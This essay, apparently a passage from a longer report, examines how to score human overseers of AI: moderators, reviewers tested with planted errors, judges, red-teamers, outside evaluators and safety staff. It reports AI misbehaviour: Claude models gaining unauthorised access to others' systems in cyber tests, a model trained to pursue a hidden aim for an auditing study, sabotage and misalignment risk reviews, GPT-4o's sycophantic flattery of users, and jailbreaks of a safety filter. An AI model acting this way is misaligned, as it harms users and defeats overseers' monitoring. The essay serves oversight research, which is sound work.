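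One auditor told Newton that moderators who disputed his rulings had confronted him in the car park and threatened to beat him up if he didn't change them. He said he had started bringing a gun to work. An auditor in that position has a strong reason to be lenient. Facebook could have reduced the risk by hiding auditors' names and sending disputes to someone who didn't know the auditor or the moderator.

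The target was also a poor measure of moderation overall. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that its review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content.

Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave this work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle moderators' claims about their mental health. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals, including automated ones, might be mistakes. It said it was using language models to give a second opinion on some posts and more often requiring several reviewers to agree before removing content. Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has barred very large platforms such as Facebook from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. These changes add checks on decisions,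 but they don't show whether contractors still score moderators the way Newton described.

### Planted errors and the problem of rare targets

Employers can plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, much as they give raters gold questions. Airports have done this for years with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was fake. This gives the employer a detection rate and gives the screener practice and immediate feedback.

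Practice matters because people miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare. A later study found a similar effect in newly trained US airport screeners.

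Haste may be part of the problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, though later experiments with harder images still found an effect. An "undo" button is still worth including in review software because it is easy to add.

If reviewers of AI outputs behave in the same way, their detection rates will fall as the systems improve. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. In 10,000 outputs, reviewers with the volunteers' miss rates would let through 160 of 1,000 errors before the change and 30 of 100 after it. The public would be better off, even though the reviewers' miss rate would rise from 16% to 30%. An employer who punished reviewers for the lower detection rate would be blaming them for the improvement in the AI.

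Planting errors makes errors more common. If real errors occur in 0.5% of outputs and the employer plants them in another 2%, the reviewer sees five times as many. The employer then measures how well reviewers do with planted errors, and can't assume they would do as well without them. Another option is short practice sessions. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that brief sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

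A reviewer's score for catching planted errors can become misleading once pay or a job depends on it. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. They may also override anything remotely suspicious, since overriding every output would catch every planted error. The employer therefore has to count mistaken overrides too. And testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A reviewer might catch every wrong date of birth and never notice that a hiring system marks down women who took maternity leave.

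Good scores on planted errors should therefore agree with the results of an outside test. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, about a decade after projected threats had become routine at US airports. The undercover tests also covered body searches, so they don't prove that the projected threats were useless, but they showed a weakness in the whole checkpoint that no score based on X-ray images could have revealed.

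With AI decisions, the employer must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect. If a reviewer accepts a fake refusal of a benefit, the software has to cancel it before anyone receives a letter. Inventing applicants is safer than altering the files of real ones.

### When the reviewer is a judge

The AI Act generally treats tools that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. It exempts from this category systems that perform only a preparatory task, but Langer and colleagues note uncertainty about how to read this exception. A tool that summarises a file might seem preparatory, but a judge who relies on the summary may never see what it left out.

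Courts may expect judges to oversee the AI tools they use. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, concludes that this task is too big for judges alone and proposes another way to involve them. One difficulty is that a judge sees only one case at a time. If a tool omits an important precedent in 3% of cases, a judge who uses it in 200 cases will encounter about six omissions and may notice none. Gaube and colleagues propose adding a separate group of people to monitor a system across many cases. A court could give that work to technical staff and some specially trained judges.

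*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines US bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing a defendant. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. A rule against overrides would have stopped these judges too. The result concerns predictions of defendants' misconduct, which later events can partly test, but most legal questions have no such test.

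A judge's override rate is how often that judge reached a different result from the software, so pressure to change the rate is pressure to change the results. This is a problem for a court that wants to find its weaker judges and tell them to override less. Under the German rule that criticism must not lead a judge to decide differently, a court president who told a judge to follow the software more often would very probably be acting unlawfully. Telling a judge to follow it less often seems open to the same objection, even if the judge has been accepting everything without reading it.

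This is a practical worry because deployers must keep logs, which may show which suggestions each judge accepted. Courts should keep those records away from anyone who appraises or promotes judges. They can still study automation bias with invented cases, like those GAO suggested for veterans' claims. Judges would decide the cases anonymously, and half of the copies would include a wrong suggestion. If judges who see the wrong suggestion reach the wrong result much more often than those who don't, the court needs to change the tool or the training.

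## Red-teamers, outside evaluators and safety staff

Red-teamers are harder to score than reviewers tested with planted errors, because nobody knows how many faults a new AI system has. A red-teamer who reports none may have tested a safe system or searched badly. Outside evaluators and a company's own safety staff are just as hard to score, because their most important judgments concern harms that haven't happened yet.

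### When a search finds nothing

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omitted transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

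Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude examined those more closely. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It is more reassuring than the first scan, both because it was larger and because it found all four known incidents. A search that catches only half of all incidents would have done that about 6% of the time. But the result provides little evidence about incidents that leave none of the signs the filter looked for.

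The value of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a fault:

P(fault | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Here π is the probability of a serious fault before testing, and d is the probability that the testers would find it. If π is 50% and d is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault to about 9%. If d is 30%, the probability only falls to about 41%.

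Companies can easily report how many people tested a system and for how long, but neither number is d. In 2025, Anthropic reported offering up to $15,000 for a single method that defeated a prototype of its *Constitutional Classifiers* filter on every question in a test. None of the 183 people who tried found one in an estimated 3,000 hours. Anthropic later put a revised version online for about a week, and one of 339 participants succeeded. The comparison isn't clean, because the revised version refused far fewer harmless requests, but the 3,000 hours without a success had looked like strong evidence that the filter would hold.

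One can estimate d by planting a fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. Three of the four teams that audited it discovered the aim. The fourth team failed, but it had no access to the training data or the model's internals. A manager who scored the teams on results alone would have marked it down for that lack of access.

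### What a count of findings rewards

The simplest score for a red-teamer is the number of successful attacks. Attack counts can be very uneven. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected nearly 39,000 attacks from 324 crowd workers, roughly 50 of whom produced about 80% of the attacks. The researchers also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, so the number of successes depended partly on who judged the attacks.

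Paying per success makes this worse, because varying a working attack is much quicker than creating a new one. Suppose a red-teamer has 40 hours and can either write 80 variants of one minor fault or find two serious new ones. A second payment scheme pays once for each underlying fault, so the 80 variants would earn $100 in total, while the two serious faults would earn $3,000 each.

| 40 hours of work | $100 per successful attack | Payment by severity, once per fault |
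|---|---|---|
| 80 variants of one minor fault | $8,000 | $100 |
| Two serious new faults | $200 | $6,000 |
| A careful search that finds nothing | $0 | $0 |

The second scheme is clearly better, but if it pays only the first person to report a fault, testers have a reason to hide their work from each other. Someone also has to decide which faults count as serious. A developer that rates the findings about its own product has much the same conflict of interest as the Board of Veterans' Appeals had when it defined its own errors.

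Neither scheme pays for the work in the last row, although a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its testers tried without success. The company could pay testers a fixed fee for their time and require a write-up of failed attempts, which would also save the next tester from repeating them. Testers could pad the write-up, so the company should have someone else repeat a random sample of the attempts.

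Instead of relying on a raw count, a company can also measure coverage by listing the kinds of harm it worries about and checking that testers spent time on each, though the list will miss any harm nobody thought of. Comparing two teams' findings can give a rough idea of how many faults remain undiscovered. If one team finds n1 faults, another finds n2, and both find m of the same ones, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m.

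Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15. If ten of these are the same, the estimated total is 30, of which the teams have found 25. If only three are the same, the estimate is 100, of which they have found 32. In the second case the teams found more faults but probably missed far more too. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Since both teams will tend to find the easy faults, the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

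A payment rule that rejects duplicates would destroy this information, because testers would stop reporting faults that they thought someone else had found.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Testers can also notice a fault but fail to stop a release. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

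OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release. OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, along with safety tests that mostly covered misuse by malicious people. It also tried the model with a small number of users. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company called "vibe checks".

OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the good results and a few testers' unease, and it released the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving,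 and the next day it began restoring the old version.

The numbers were less independent of the training than they seemed. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it partly tested how well the model had learned to win users' approval. The testers' unease was among the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on that approval.

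OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and announced six changes:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception and unreliability, can now block a release, even without a precise measurement and when user trials look good.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- The company will improve its automated tests and user trials.
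- It will test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was following the automated tests and user trials instead of the vibe checks.

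That is easier to say afterwards. OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and 20% of the rest. An update that made testers uneasy would then have about a 31% chance of a serious problem. That wouldn't justify blocking every such release, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers. OpenAI could estimate the real figures by recording testers' doubts before each release.

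The testers dissented, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they were afraid to speak, but the people deciding gave their view too little weight. Scoring testers by how well they predicted the company's automated results would have made this worse, because the testers who were right would have scored badly.

### Outside evaluators and their access

An outside evaluator needs the AI company's permission to see most of what matters, and may get less access next time if it upsets the company. An international judge who needs a government's support for another term is in a similar position. METR has in the past declined payment from the companies it evaluates but accepted free access to their models, so upsetting a company puts its access at risk more than its income.

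METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, and both organisations revised their documents during the process. METR agreed with the report's conclusion. In March, METR (2026) criticised the strength of Anthropic's reasoning about possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Both times METR published its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded.

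*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was harsher. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

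When an evaluator agrees with the company, the reason matters more than the agreement. Models keep getting more capable, so a conclusion that depends on their current limits won't hold for long. A score that recorded only whether the evaluator agreed would leave out the reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and has to trust METR's correction without seeing those examples.

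Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was checking the text. This is good evidence that METR was willing to criticise a company it hoped to work with again. It is weaker evidence that vetoes are harmless, because the public never sees a review that a company blocks, and an evaluator who fears a veto can soften the draft beforehand. METR also agreed that the risk was low, and a finding of high risk would be a much harder test for both organisations.

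### Deeper access, and what the public can check

The terms have since changed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto what they published.

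Anthropic can still redact confidential material, but METR may disclose the redactions and whether its findings depend on the missing material. Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

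METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The new terms let the evaluators see much more and publish an unwelcome finding, but readers could check less of the evidence behind it.

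In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, though she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. This would let outside scientists form their own views and, she argues, notice which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. She also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend their time investigating and producing new evidence.

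In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can be independent, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to Gyges, the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

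These are serious objections, though they don't explain why METR published such critical reviews. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on the point Gyges raises, because a bank can't send its supervisors away. A legal right of access would fix that, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from growing close to the people they see every day. Rotating them, as Laux suggests for auditors, might help.

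### Testers without an invitation

Independent researchers often test a model through an ordinary account. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who reports a fault may lose the account or face a legal threat. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

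US law gives outside testers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. It is less clear that this policy helps people who test whether a chatbot gives biased or dangerous advice, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing them or closing their accounts.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for models that could pose "systemic" risks, the largest-scale harms under the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for what they find and publish. In return, evaluators mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their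 findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The code also requires independent evaluation as part of a company's own risk assessment, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies less reason to help train more. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

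### Safety staff who leave

Company employees know more than outside evaluators and have more to lose. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, although his equity made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

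A threat can keep people silent even if nobody carries it out. Nobody knows how many former employees held back criticism because of the agreement, since there is no record of what they didn't say.

In one of two very public resignations in 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Hubinger stayed at the company but also saw a serious danger, and he and Coxon seem to have disagreed more about whether Anthropic was handling it responsibly.

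David Robinson, who had been in charge of writing OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Cotra notes that both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety, which supports OpenAI's claim about slowing down but doesn't address Robinson's complaint about culture.

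Giving up a well-paid job is a fairly good sign that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. Two resignations also don't show how many colleagues agree. People who leave lose access to the evidence and their vote in the next decision, so if critics can be heard only by resigning, the company will gradually have fewer of them.

### Rules for people who speak up

Laws now protect some of the people who give these warnings. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report dangers, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. In the EU, the AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to cover people who report breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to protect whistleblowers.

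| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Workers at companies that signed |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | A breach of the AI Act | Systemic risks from the company's models |
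| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on it | The company or an authority; the public in limited circumstances | The competent authorities |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. The EU directive likewise makes the employer justify the punishment.

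SB 53 does little for most overseers because it protects employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks, which leaves out contractors who rate answers and outside red-teamers. The EU directive covers more people, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and a company can take a grave risk without breaking a rule. The code partly fills this gap because it covers reports about the risk itself.

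These rules also suit a serious accusation better than a vague doubt. OpenAI's testers in 2025 had only a feeling that something was off, not a crime or catastrophe to report. The code lists anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. These surveys can reveal that people are keeping quiet, which few other measures can do, but they won't find a particular fault. In a team of six, however, it may be easy to guess who gave a critical answer.

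### Whether expert judgment can be scored

Measuring how good experts' judgment is may be even harder than getting them to speak freely. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The test first needed a reliable record of those preferences, and the attempt to get one shows how often experts disagree.

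The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored alone at first, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the discussion, so partners who simply gave in to each other wouldn't raise the measured agreement.

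| Preferences the team compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and the improvement among confident researchers comes from only 65 to 76 comparisons, so chance could explain it. The final set includes only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The 77% therefore describes how often experts agree when one of them sees a clear difference. It is an estimate, because it often relies on combining two people's scores to simulate another expert's preference.

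Agreement between experts can be turned into a rough measure of accuracy. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. They agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives

q = ½(1 + √(2a − 1))

Agreement of 53% implies that experts are right about 62% of the time, and 77% implies about 87%, so even a perfect judge would match the labels on the clear cases only 87% of the time. If neither proposal is better overall because researchers value different things, the formula doesn't apply, and a low score doesn't mean the judge made mistakes.

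For ordinary cases, a score based on agreement would be almost useless for assessing one person. An employer would need about 3,000 comparisons to tell an expert who scores 53% from someone tossing a coin, with a 5% risk of error each way. The researchers in the study took 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, which gives 15 comparisons between answers to the same question. At that speed, testing one expert would take about 300 hours.

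The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It did better with more thinking, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting. Newer models haven't obviously improved on this. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. For now, a company can't use such models to grade its safety staff's judgment of proposals.

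An AI judge did better in *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. The model fell short of the experts only on soundness, the criterion on which they agreed least. Safety staff are often asked to judge soundness, that is, whether an argument holds up.

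Agreement between AI judges is an even poorer guide. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had two human annotators and several models judge whether later research had answered 90 scientific questions. Two leading models from different companies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, three times the kappa between the two people. A company that checked its AI judges only against each other would think them far more reliable than the comparison with people supports.

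Some expert judgments can be checked against events instead of opinions. Before a release, a tester could state the probability that the company will have to withdraw the model within a month. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model is withdrawn and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the model is withdrawn, a tester who said 30% scores 0.49 and a colleague who said 5% scores 0.90. If it isn't, they score 0.09 and 0.0025. Over many releases, testers score best on average by giving honest forecasts, and they gain nothing by copying the majority.

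This works for failures that are common and appear quickly, such as the one in April 2025. It can't show who is right about a catastrophe that might happen once. And when a company cancels a release because of a tester's warning, nobody finds out whether the tester was right.
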